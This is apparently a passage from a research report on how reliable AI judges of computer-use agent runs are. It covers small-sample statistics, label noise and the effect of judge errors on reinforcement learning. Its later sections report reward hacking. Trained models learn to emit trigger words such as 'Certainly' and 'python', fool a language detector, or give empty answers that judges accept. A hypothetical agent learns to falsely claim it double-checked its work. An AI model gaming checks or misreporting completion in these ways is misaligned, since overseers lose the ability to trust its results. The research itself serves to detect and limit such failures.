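Planning errors appear in 86% of the failed runs. On the hard subset, judges catch planning errors more often than action errors, and action errors more often than perception errors. Planning errors tend to show in the agent's text, but a misread number doesn't, because the agent reports it as confidently as a correct one. In one case, an agent reached the right Yahoo Finance statistics page for Nvidia shares but misread both the stock's beta and the period it covered.

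This division isn't always clear, however. In a planning failure from the same benchmark, an agent repeatedly failed to insert an image into a drawing in the design program LibreCAD and then saved the file. The successful save hid the earlier errors, and the drawing, though visibly wrong, could be mistaken for a finished one. A single run can also be labeled with both a planning error and a perception error, so the results by failure type don't show which error caused the judge's mistake.

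When results are split by failure type, every run in a group is a failure, so a judge's accuracy on that group is its fail recall. The base rate doesn't affect this figure, but the figure can't show whether the judge is too strict, because a judge that always answers "fail" would score 100% on every type. Accuracy on a platform such as Windows is a mixture of recall and fail recall, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy on a failure type such as perception errors.

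A judge's fail recall can change as an agent improves, because the mix of failures changes. Suppose a judge catches 85% of planning failures and 60% of perception failures. If nine in ten failures are planning failures, its fail recall is 82.5%. If better training then removed most of the planning failures and left the two types equally common, fail recall would fall to 72.5%, even though the judge hadn't changed. Recalculating precision at the new base rate would miss this drop because that calculation keeps fail recall fixed. Labeled failed runs from the new agent would reveal it.

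### Applications

*CUARewardBench* reports precision and NPV for separate applications. The groups are small enough to work out the underlying counts from the percentages. For the operating-system tasks, for example, GLM-4.5V with the lenient prompt has a precision of 68.4%, or 13/19, and an NPV of 85.7%, or 6/7. These counts imply 26 runs, 14 of them successful, and the other judges' ratios fit the same totals. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5V with the lenient prompt in five categories.

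| Category | Runs (successes) | Accepted (succeeded) | Rejected (failed) | Precision | NPV | Recall | Fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLC, a media player | 20 (12) | 12 (11) | 8 (7) | 91.7% | 87.5% | 92% | 88% |
| Operating system | 26 (14) | 19 (13) | 7 (6) | 68.4% | 85.7% | 93% | 50% |
| Thunderbird, an email program | 16 (8) | 6 (6) | 10 (8) | 100% | 80.0% | 75% | 100% |
| Impress, a slide editor | 28 (14) | 17 (12) | 11 (9) | 70.6% | 81.8% | 86% | 64% |
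| Calc, a spreadsheet program | 34 (17) | 19 (15) | 15 (13) | 78.9% | 86.7% | 88% | 76% |

In each category, 50% to 60% of the runs succeeded, so differences in the success rate explain little of the variation in precision. The judge seems to treat the categories differently, accepting half of the failed runs on operating-system tasks, one in eight on VLC tasks and none on Thunderbird tasks.

But those fractions are 6 of 12, 1 of 8 and 0 of 8. The 100% precision on Thunderbird is based on only six accepted runs, and one further, wrong acceptance would have lowered it to 86%. Two other judges also reach 100% there, with about as few acceptances. With so many applications and judges, a few extreme values will occur by chance.

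The choice of average also matters when groups are small. The mean of the five precisions is 82%, while the pooled precision is 57/73, or 78%. The mean gives Thunderbird's six acceptances as much weight as Calc's nineteen. It is the better summary if each application matters equally, but a few runs can change it more. The pooled figure is the precision a developer would get on this particular mix of runs.

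Some weaker judges do much worse on Impress than their overall accuracy suggests. GUI-OWL-32B is right on 71% of the whole benchmark, but its precision and NPV on Impress are both 50%. Since half of the Impress runs succeeded, its verdicts there carry no information. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with an overall accuracy of 62%, accepts 10 of the 14 Impress successes and 11 of the 14 failures, which is slightly worse than guessing. An agent trained on slide editing with its verdicts would receive close to random rewards. Twenty-eight runs are too few to be sure that either judge is this bad at slides, but it would be sensible to label more Impress runs before trusting them with the task.

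## Errors from small samples and wrong labels

A judge's score on a benchmark can differ from its true performance because the benchmark has too few runs or some gold labels are wrong. Collecting more runs reduces sampling error but does not reduce the error from wrong labels.

### Intervals for small groups

In the October 2025 version of *CUARewardBench*, the unanimous vote, which gives a verdict only when three judges agree, has a precision of 57.1% on Writer, a word processor, and 92.3% on the Chrome browser. A developer could easily conclude from these figures that the vote is unsafe for document editing.

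These percentages come from very few runs. Writer has 12 successful runs and 14 failed ones. Its precision of 57.1% must mean that 4 of 7 accepted runs were successful, not 8 of 14. The negative predictive value of 90.0% implies that the vote correctly rejected at least 9 failures, and 6 wrong acceptances would bring the total to at least 15. On Chrome, the precision is 12 of 13.

The *Wilson interval* gives the range of true values that fit such a count. Suppose $x$ of $n$ accepted runs succeeded, so the observed precision is $\hat p = x/n$. The interval keeps every value $p$ that lies within $z$ standard errors of $\hat p$:

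$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, intervals built this way contain the true value about 95% of the time.

| Application | Accepted (succeeded) | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 7 (4) | 57.1% | 25% to 84% |
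| Chrome | 13 (12) | 92.3% | 67% to 99% |

A simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly here. For Chrome it gives a range of 78% to 107%.

The two Wilson intervals overlap between 67% and 84%. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference, because overlap alone doesn't prove that two values are compatible. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a difference of between −2 and 68 points, so the vote may be far worse on Writer or no worse.

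Writer also stands out because it has the lowest precision of the ten applications. On the other nine, 75 of the 81 runs the vote accepted had succeeded. If the vote were equally precise on every application, the chance of three or more failures among Writer's seven accepted runs would be about 2%. The chance that at least one of the ten applications would look this bad could be as high as 20%.

Of the 13 judges in the benchmark, each a combination of model and prompt, 12 have lower precision on Writer than overall. But all 13 judged the same 26 Writer runs, so a few misleading runs could account for all 12 low values. New Writer runs would be much better evidence than more judges.

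The interval is also useful when a judge makes no false positive errors in a test. In one test by Rosset and colleagues, a version of their Universal Verifier accepted none of the roughly 59 failed runs in the in-house set. The Wilson interval for its false positive rate runs from 0% to 6%. With that version's recall of 72% and a base rate of 10%, precision would be 100% at a false positive rate of 0% and about 57% at a rate of 6%.

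### Each ratio has its own sample size

The $n$ in the formula is the denominator of the ratio, such as the number of accepted runs for precision or the number of successful runs for recall, not the size of the test set. A test set can therefore be large enough to estimate one ratio and too small to estimate another.

| Judge and test set | Ratio | Count | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
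| *SEAgent*'s judge, CUARewardBench (272 runs) | Precision | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| | Recall | 28 of 139 | 20% | 14% to 28% |
| Universal Verifier, Browserbase runs (106 runs) | Recall | about 12 of 17 | about 70% | 47% to 87% |
| | False positive rate | about 7 of 89 | about 8% | 4% to 15% |

*SEAgent*'s judge accepts so few runs that its precision is twice as uncertain as its recall. The Browserbase set contains enough failures to estimate the false positive rate roughly, but only about 17 successes, so the true recall could be below 50% or close to 90%.

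The ± in some papers measures something other than sampling error. Rosset and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same Browserbase runs and report a recall of 69% ± 7 points. That spread comes from randomness in the judge's output, so it would be zero for a judge that always gave the same answers, however small the test set. The interval of 47% to 87% accounts for chance in which runs were included in the test set.

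Both kinds of randomness can make a useless change look like an improvement. Rosset and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when they reran the judge with identical prompts. After one apparent gain, the AI agent tuning the prompts reran the judge without changing anything, got a kappa of 0.64, and concluded that the earlier result had been lucky.

Tuning a judge on the runs used to test it adds an error that confidence intervals don't include. The team developed the Universal Verifier through 32 experiments on the same 140 in-house runs it later used to report results, so some of the judge's rules may fit those runs unusually well. The Browserbase runs are a fairer test in this respect, though there are fewer of them.

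### Many attempts at few tasks

The Wilson interval assumes that runs are independent, but attempts at the same task often aren't. The judge may misread an ambiguous instruction every time. Similarly, if no screenshot shows the size of a compressed image, the judge lacks that information on every attempt.

Suppose agents make ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and a judge is right about every attempt at eight tasks and wrong about every attempt at the other two. Its accuracy is 80%. Because its judgments are all right or all wrong within each task, the 100 runs provide only ten independent pieces of evidence, and 8 out of 10 gives an interval of 49% to 94%. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of 71% to 87%, which is too narrow.

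Real cases lie between these extremes. Let $m$ be the number of runs per task and $\rho$ the correlation between the judge's errors on two runs of the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The number of independent runs that would carry the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the *design effect*. The table applies the formula to three benchmarks, with assumed values for $\rho$.

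| Test set | Runs | Tasks | Effective runs, $\rho$ = 0.1 | Effective runs, $\rho$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVR-Bench, Ubuntu runs by agents | 189 | 10 | 68 | 30 |
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 | 351 | about 1,020 | about 720 |
| OSReward | 1,019 | about 800 | about 990 | about 940 |

OSReward loses little information to repeated attempts because only one to three agents attempted each instruction. The Ubuntu agent group in ExeVR-Bench may provide no more information than 30 separate tasks would. For a fixed labelling budget, labelling runs on new tasks usually adds more information than labelling further attempts at old ones.

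A researcher can avoid guessing $\rho$ by resampling whole tasks, a method known as the *cluster bootstrap*:

1. From a benchmark with 351 tasks, draw 351 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Take every run of each drawn task, as many times as the task came up.
3. Calculate the metric on these runs.
4. Repeat several thousand times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

This works for any metric, including F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which have no simple interval formula. It needs a reasonable number of tasks, because with only ten the interval tends to be too narrow.

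### Comparing two judges on the same runs

When two judges read the same runs, the runs on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which judge is better. *McNemar's test* uses only the rest. Let $n_A$ be the number of runs that only judge A gets right and $n_B$ the number that only judge B gets right. If the judges were equally accurate, each of these runs would be as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is

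$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. When the judges disagree on only a few runs, it is safer to calculate the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses.

Suppose judge A is right on 160 of 200 runs and judge B is right on 150 of the same runs. The strength of the evidence that A is more accurate depends on how often the two disagree.

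| Only A right | Only B right | Exact probability of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |

Judge A's accuracy is 80% and judge B's is 75% in both rows, but only the upper row is good evidence that A is better. Published accuracies alone therefore can't settle such a comparison. Adding the rate at which the judges agree would be enough, because exactly one judge is right whenever their verdicts differ.

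Sun and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.71 between pairs of top judges. At that level, two judges would disagree on roughly 150 of the 1,019 runs in the full OSReward set. One judge would then have to be right on about 24 more runs than the other, or 2.4 percentage points, for the difference to be significant under McNemar's test. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 1.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.8, so the benchmark doesn't clearly separate them. Sun and colleagues say that their table identifies a top tier, not a best judge.

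A researcher can compare two judges' recall by applying the test to only the successful runs, and their fail recall by applying it to only the failed runs. The test doesn't work for precision because the two judges accept different runs. For precision, or when there are several runs per task, the researcher can resample tasks and calculate the difference between the judges each time.

### How many runs a platform needs

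Comparing one judge on two platforms is harder, because the runs are different and their random variation doesn't cancel. Suppose the judge's true recall is $p_1$ on one platform and $p_2$ on the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, each platform needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

successful runs. The table gives the result for gaps of ten points.

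| Recall on the two platforms | Successes per platform | Runs per platform, 50% base rate | Runs per platform, 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | about 140 | about 280 | about 1,400 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 | about 390 | about 2,000 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 | about 580 | about 2,900 |

Repeated attempts at the same tasks raise these numbers by the design effect. Halving the gap to five points would roughly quadruple them.

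Current benchmarks have too few successful runs per group to reliably detect differences in recall. OSReward has 105 Windows runs. If 43% of them succeeded, as in the full set, there are about 45 Windows successes. A judge with 80% recall on Windows and 90% elsewhere would show a statistically significant gap only about 37% of the time. The groups in ExeVR-Bench have about 100 successes each, which gives a roughly 50% chance of detecting the same gap. In CUARewardBench, with 8 to 17 successes per application, the chance is only slightly above 10%.

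Comparing two judges on one platform takes fewer runs because both judges read the same ones. If the judges disagree on 15% of the successes and their recalls differ by ten points, about 115 successes are enough.

### Scripts as gold labels

All these calculations treat the gold labels as correct. If some are wrong, a larger test set makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error they cause. When 5% of labels are wrong at random, a judge with 90% accuracy will score about 86%. Sampling error falls to four points at a little over 200 runs, so in larger test sets wrong labels can matter more than the number of runs.

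The rule-based verifiers in Lù and colleagues' study had a recall of only 55.9% and a precision of 83.8% against expert labels. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The script would fail an agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, because the answer had to match the words "Acadia National Park" exactly.

Suppose a researcher uses these scripts as the gold labels to test a judge that always agrees with the experts. The judge's measured recall would equal the scripts' precision, which is the share of script-approved runs that the experts also approve (83.8%). Its measured precision would equal the scripts' recall, which is the share of expert-approved runs that the scripts also approve (55.9%). About 44% of the runs the judge accepts would therefore be counted as errors, even though the experts approve all of them.

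The scripts also treat agents very differently. The table gives success rates on WebArena.

| Agent's model | Success rate, experts | Success rate, scripts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 24.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 16.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 4.0 points |

Qwen2.5-VL is better than GPT-4o according to the scripts, but worse according to the experts. When scored against the scripts, a judge that agreed with the experts would look very lenient on Claude's runs but only slightly lenient on Qwen's. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the judge is biased towards Claude.

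### How often people agree

Human labels are better, but people also disagree about what counts as success. Lù and colleagues found 89.3% agreement between annotators, but measured it only on GPT-4o's WebArena runs, which are at most 100 of the 1,302 runs. If two annotators independently make mistakes at a rate $e$, they disagree on a fraction $2e(1-e)$ of the runs, so 10.7% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 5.7% for each annotator.

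The Browserbase annotators agreed less often, giving the same verdict on 79.6% of runs before they saw the judge's reasoning. By the same formula, this implies an error rate of about 11.5% for each annotator. These estimates assume that each disputed run has a right answer, but some may not, because annotators can reasonably differ about how strictly to read an instruction. Mistakes that both annotators make don't show up as disagreement.

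Agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. After the Browserbase annotators saw the judge's reasoning, their agreement with each other rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. They now labelled fewer runs as successes, so the agreement expected by chance rose from about 53% to 63%.

Sun and colleagues used the most thorough procedure. Three annotators labeled each run, and two senior reviewers handled disputes. The team also discarded runs that still had quality problems and rechecked the labels in the hard subset. The process took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes for each run in the final benchmark.

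If three annotators each independently mislabeled 5.7% of runs, they would disagree on about 16% of runs and all be wrong on only about 0.02%. OSReward's annotators disagreed on at least 14% of the full set, since most of the 284 runs in its hard subset are ones they disagreed on. The 0.02% is too low, however, because annotators' mistakes are not independent when a failed run looks like a finished task and can mislead all three.

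### A perfect judge and imperfect labels

The effect of a 5% label error rate on measured recall depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs succeeded and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. On average, 5 successes are then labeled as failures and 45 failures as successes. A judge that makes no errors accepts exactly the 100 runs that succeeded, but these include only 95 of the 140 runs labeled as successes, so its measured recall is about 68%.

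| | Gold success | Gold failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Judge rejects** | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The perfect judge has a measured recall of 95/140, or 68%. Its measured accuracy and precision are both 95%, and its fail recall is 99.4%. Recall falls the most because almost a third of the runs with a gold label of success actually failed, and the judge correctly rejects them.

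With base rate $b$ and label error rate $e$, the perfect judge's measured recall is

$$\frac{b(1-e)}{b(1-e) + (1-b)e}$$

| Base rate | Measured recall | Measured fail recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 27% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 99.7% |

Foody's simulations found that wrong labels make recall depend on the base rate. A judge could seem to miss far more successes on a hard task set than on an easy one, even if it made no mistakes on either. When successes are rare, the best use of an annotator's time is to check the runs labelled as successes, because a few wrong labels there make up a large share of the class.

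### A recheck of thirty runs

Rosset and colleagues checked AgentRewardBench in this way. They drew a random sample of 30 from the 312 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful and in which the agent had stopped before its step limit. One expert examined the sample and judged that 8 of the runs had failed.

The team's figure of 27% is the share of gold success labels that are wrong, or one minus the precision of the gold labels. The team calls it a false positive rate, but a false positive rate divides by the runs that truly failed, and the 30 runs here were all labelled successes. If 27% of all 312 gold success labels were wrong, that would be about 83 labels. If the benchmark's other labels are correct, 1,029 of its runs truly failed, and the annotators' false positive rate would be about 8%.

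The sample is also small. The Wilson interval for 8 out of 30 is 14% to 44%, or between 44 and 139 wrong labels among the 312. The recheck also depends on one person applying Rosset and colleagues' definition of success. In their published example, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. That is a clear enough failure, but the judgment in other cases may depend on how strictly one reads the task.

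Even so, the result matters for AgentRewardBench's headline figures. Its best judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8%. The judge rejected only 17% of the gold successes, so if 27% of them had really failed, it must have accepted some of those failures. Its true precision would then be at most 62%, assuming the runs labelled as failures did fail. If it accepted mislabelled runs at the same rate as real successes, its precision would be about 51%. The recheck covered only labelled successes, so it can't show whether some labelled failures were really successes, which could raise the precision.

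### Errors that the judge shares with the labels

Wrong labels lowered the perfect judge's score, but they had raised GPT-4o's. The difference depends on what a judge does with the mislabelled runs. Let $A$ be the judge's true accuracy, $e$ the share of runs with a wrong label, and $q$ the share of those runs on which the judge is wrong too. A judge loses credit when it is right about a mislabelled run and gains credit when it makes the same mistake as the label. Its measured accuracy is therefore

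$$A' = A - e(1-q) + eq = A + e(2q - 1)$$

Wrong labels inflate the score whenever the judge is also wrong on more than half of the mislabelled runs. For a judge with a true accuracy of 90% and a label error rate of 5%:

| How errors relate | $q$ | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors | 10% | 86% |
| The judge is wrong on half of the mislabelled runs | 50% | 90% |
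| The judge repeats every error in the labels | 100% | 95% |

Annotators and judges are likely to make the same errors when the same evidence misleads them both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs succeeded, and in 45 of the failures both the annotator and the judge believe the agent's false claim of success. If they make no other mistakes, the judge's measured precision and recall are both 100%, but its true precision is 100/145, or 69%. If the judge had made independent mistakes on the same number of failed runs, its measured precision would have been lower.

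Labels produced by other judges are riskier. In CUARewardBench, three judges reached 178 unanimous verdicts, of which 15 were wrong. If a developer used those verdicts as gold labels, each judge would score 100% against them, even though 8% of the labels would be wrong.

Annotators can also adopt the judge's errors. The Browserbase annotators labeled runs on their own, then again after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. The verifier's kappa rose from 0.39 against the first labels to 0.63 against the second, and its recall rose from 38% to 65%. The kappa of 0.58 that Rosset and colleagues give as their main result is an average over three runs of the judge.

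Many of these changes were probably corrections. One annotator had accepted a run in which the agent was looking for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, but the judge identified a cheaper car in the search results. In cases like this, the later label is more accurate, and the judge should be counted as correct. But wrong arguments can also persuade people, and the published figures don't separate those cases from corrections. An experiment could show some annotators an argument for the opposite verdict and count how many change their minds.

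Rechecking labels can introduce a similar bias if, to save work, researchers look only at runs on which the judge and the gold label disagree. This corrects only the labels that counted against the judge and leaves every shared error in place, so measured accuracy becomes $A + eq$, which is never below the true accuracy. To find shared errors, annotators also have to recheck a random sample of the runs on which the judge and the label agree, without seeing either verdict.

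## Experiments that train or select with imperfect verdicts

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the developer uses the verdict. A failed run that the judge accepts can serve as an example for an agent to imitate, earn a reward in reinforcement learning, or be selected as the attempt that a user receives.

### Filtering runs for imitation

Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs, of which 10% succeeded, and wants to keep only successes as training data.

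| Judge | Successes kept | Failures kept | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 90% fail recall | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 50% |
| 60% recall, 99% fail recall | 600 | 90 | 690 | 13% |

Precision is the fraction of kept runs that are successes. Yield is the number of successes kept per run collected, which equals recall times the base rate. The first judge's yield is 9% and the second's is 6%. If runs are cheap, the second judge is the better filter, because from 15,000 runs it would keep 900 successes, as many as the first judge keeps from 10,000, and only 135 failures. If each run takes an hour on a virtual machine, the extra 5,000 runs might cost more than paying people to recheck the 1,800 runs the first judge kept.

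The best filter in *CUARewardBench*, the unanimous vote of three judges, had about 90% precision on a set where half the runs succeeded. If only 10% of runs succeeded and the filter's error rates stayed the same, it would keep about 570 successes and 610 failures from 10,000 runs.

A training set in which half the runs are failures can still improve the agent. An agent that started at a 10% success rate and copied the first judge's accepted runs exactly would then succeed half the time. A second round of attempts and filtering would raise that to 90%, but only if the judge errs at random. If it instead accepts every failure of one kind and rejects the rest, the failures that remain after the first round are all of that kind, and the second round removes none of them.

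### The reward under constant error rates

In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from how each run's reward compares with the average of its group, so constant errors partly cancel. Let $r$ be 1 for a run that truly succeeded and 0 for one that failed, and let $\tilde r$ be the judge's verdict. With recall $R$ and false positive rate $f$, the expected reward is

$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = f + (R-f)\,r = f + Jr$$

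where $J$ is Youden's J. If a share $s$ of the group truly succeeded, the expected group mean is $f + Js$. Subtracting it gives

$$E[\tilde r - \text{group mean}] = J\,(r - s)$$

The constant $f$ cancels, leaving the correct signal $r - s$ multiplied by $J$. A judge with 90% recall and a 15% false positive rate has a $J$ of 0.75. In a group of eight runs with two successes, this judge shrinks the expected signal from 0.75 to 0.56 for a success and from −0.25 to −0.19 for a failure, so the signs stay correct.

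On *CUARewardBench*, GLM-4.5V had a J of 0.60 with the strict prompt and 0.63 with the lenient one. The two prompts led to very different errors, but by this measure they would give almost equally strong reward signals. *SEAgent*'s judge had a J of 0.11. Halving J halves the signal but not the chance variation in the verdicts, so training needs roughly four times as many runs to average out the same amount of noise.

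The derivation assumes that, within a group, a run's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it succeeded or failed. It also assumes that the training method doesn't divide the rewards by their standard deviation, though standard GRPO does.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what the division changes. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the attempts at a task, the average gap between the normalized rewards of successes and failures is

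$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

For a perfect judge, $J$ is 1 and $q$ equals the task's true success rate $b$. The fraction of the perfect judge's gap that an imperfect judge preserves is therefore

$$J\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{q(1-q)}}$$

This is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) from earlier. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation means that MCC, rather than J, measures how much signal remains, and MCC depends on the success rate. The next table compares two judges that each have a J of 0.8. One accepts every success and 20% of failures, and the other rejects every failure and 20% of successes.

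| True success rate on the task | Signal kept, only false positives | Signal kept, only false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 88% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 90% | 88% | 53% |

On hard tasks, false positives weaken the signal more. On easy tasks, false negatives do.

Rad and colleagues also follow the agent's success rate over time. If J is above 0, the success rate rises toward 100%, and errors only slow the rise. If J is 0, it does not change systematically, and if J is negative, it falls steadily. They tested this by corrupting the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. As predicted, learning changed direction at a J of about 0.

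The theory assumes that the agent succeeds at least occasionally. On a task that it never solves, a perfect judge gives every attempt 0 and the agent learns nothing. A judge with a 15% false positive rate would accept at least one failed attempt in 73% of groups of eight, and training would reinforce whatever the accepted attempts did. These updates cancel out over many groups if the judge's errors are random, but they add up if it keeps accepting the same kind of failure.

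### Experiments with random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the public MBPP dataset, with three unit tests per problem and 16 attempts per group. The reward was the share of tests passed. They swapped passes and failures for the whole group with a chosen probability. They scored the trained models on 90 other problems using the correct test results.

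| Groups inverted | Youden's J | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The model scored 0.487 before training. Inverting 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than a point on average, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Later papers cite the study as evidence that up to 15% noise is tolerable, but Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish any threshold.

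Inverting a whole group is also a mild error. It exactly reverses every advantage in the group, so training still moves in the correct direction on average as long as fewer than half the groups are inverted. Inverting individual attempts at a rate of 10% gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. Inverting individual test results gave 0.854. A judge that reads each run separately will often be wrong about one attempt and right about the next, so the results for individual attempts are probably more relevant to agents. However, they come from only two training runs each.

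*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies, reports a similar tolerance in mathematics. One Qwen model reached 72.0% on a set of math problems when 40% of the questions had inverted rewards, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training in that study ran for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Slower learning leads to a lower final score when training stops early or a penalty holds the model back.

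### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

An agent cannot exploit a judge that accepts a random 5% of failures, but if the judge accepts every failure containing a certain phrase, the agent can learn to write that phrase. The derivation's first assumption then no longer holds, because failures with and without the phrase have different chances of acceptance.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a checker that was always right and added one error at a time. The table shows how often the trained models answered new sums correctly. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B answered 21% correctly and OLMo3 7B answered 16% correctly.

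| Error in the checker | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common math formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
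| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The checker that rejected a formatting mark did almost no lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the mark. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

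Systematic false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, which left little to learn from. Models trained with "Certainly" mostly put the word in front of their normal working, but those trained with "python" learned to write code and make up its output, which ruined their answers.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They score each answer with the correct checker, subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation, then average the result over the answers $S_t$ that contain the trigger $t$:

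$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

$C(t)$ is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. The team tested dozens of three-word triggers, including these:

| Trigger | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
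| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two triggers were about equally common before training, so the checker would have had similar false positive rates for both, but only the model rewarded for "reason step by" collapsed. It ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" also appeared in worse-than-average answers, but it was rare enough that training on correct answers removed it before it could spread.

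A checker with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer had a lower initial false positive rate than one that accepted them on both sides. The models trained with the one-sided checker did worse, probably because it rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

The same thing could happen to a judge of agent runs. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successes, every failure that ends with the agent saying it double-checked the result, and 5% of other failures. If 2% of failures end with this claim, the false positive rate is 6.9% and J is 0.83, which looks very good. But a failure with the claim earns a reward of 1, while a success earns 0.9 on average, so training favors making the claim. Once 80% of failures end with it, the false positive rate is 81% and J is 0.09.

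This example is plausible because OSReward's judges relied heavily on the agent's text. Whether such a weakness leads to a plateau or a collapse would depend on how claims of completion relate to success. In AgentRewardBench, runs that the agent ended itself succeeded far more often than runs that hit the step limit. If claims of completion follow the same pattern, they have a positive conditional advantage at first, so an agent trained on them might improve for a while and then plateau, rather than collapse like the "python" model.

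The harm also depends on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty checker didn't affect it. A developer who tests a judge on one agent's runs can't assume it is safe for training another.

Studies with real judges found similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that could be swayed by the opening words of an answer. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, training collapsed in five of ten attempts, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate, which fits Egashira and colleagues' results. The rate still matters when errors are random, as the drop at 40% in Plesner and colleagues' experiment shows.

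Using a correct checker at every tenth training step largely prevented the plateaus in the arithmetic experiments, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. For agents, rule-based verifiers could serve as the correct checker on a subset of tasks, though none of these studies tested this.

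### False positives in an ordinary test suite

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, so their experiment doesn't show how often such errors occur naturally. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used the errors already present in MBPP's tests. Each problem has about three original tests, which some wrong programs pass every time. A related project wrote about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on 250 problems, rewarding the model for passing the original tests in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang had fixed the main comparison and its margin in advance.

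The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training, but on new problems the models trained with the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). That was well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set, so these false positives did little measurable damage.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests also stayed at about 15% throughout training. On the problem with the largest persistent group of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different from each other. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. The model apparently had no common trick to learn, unlike when a single word earns reward on every problem.

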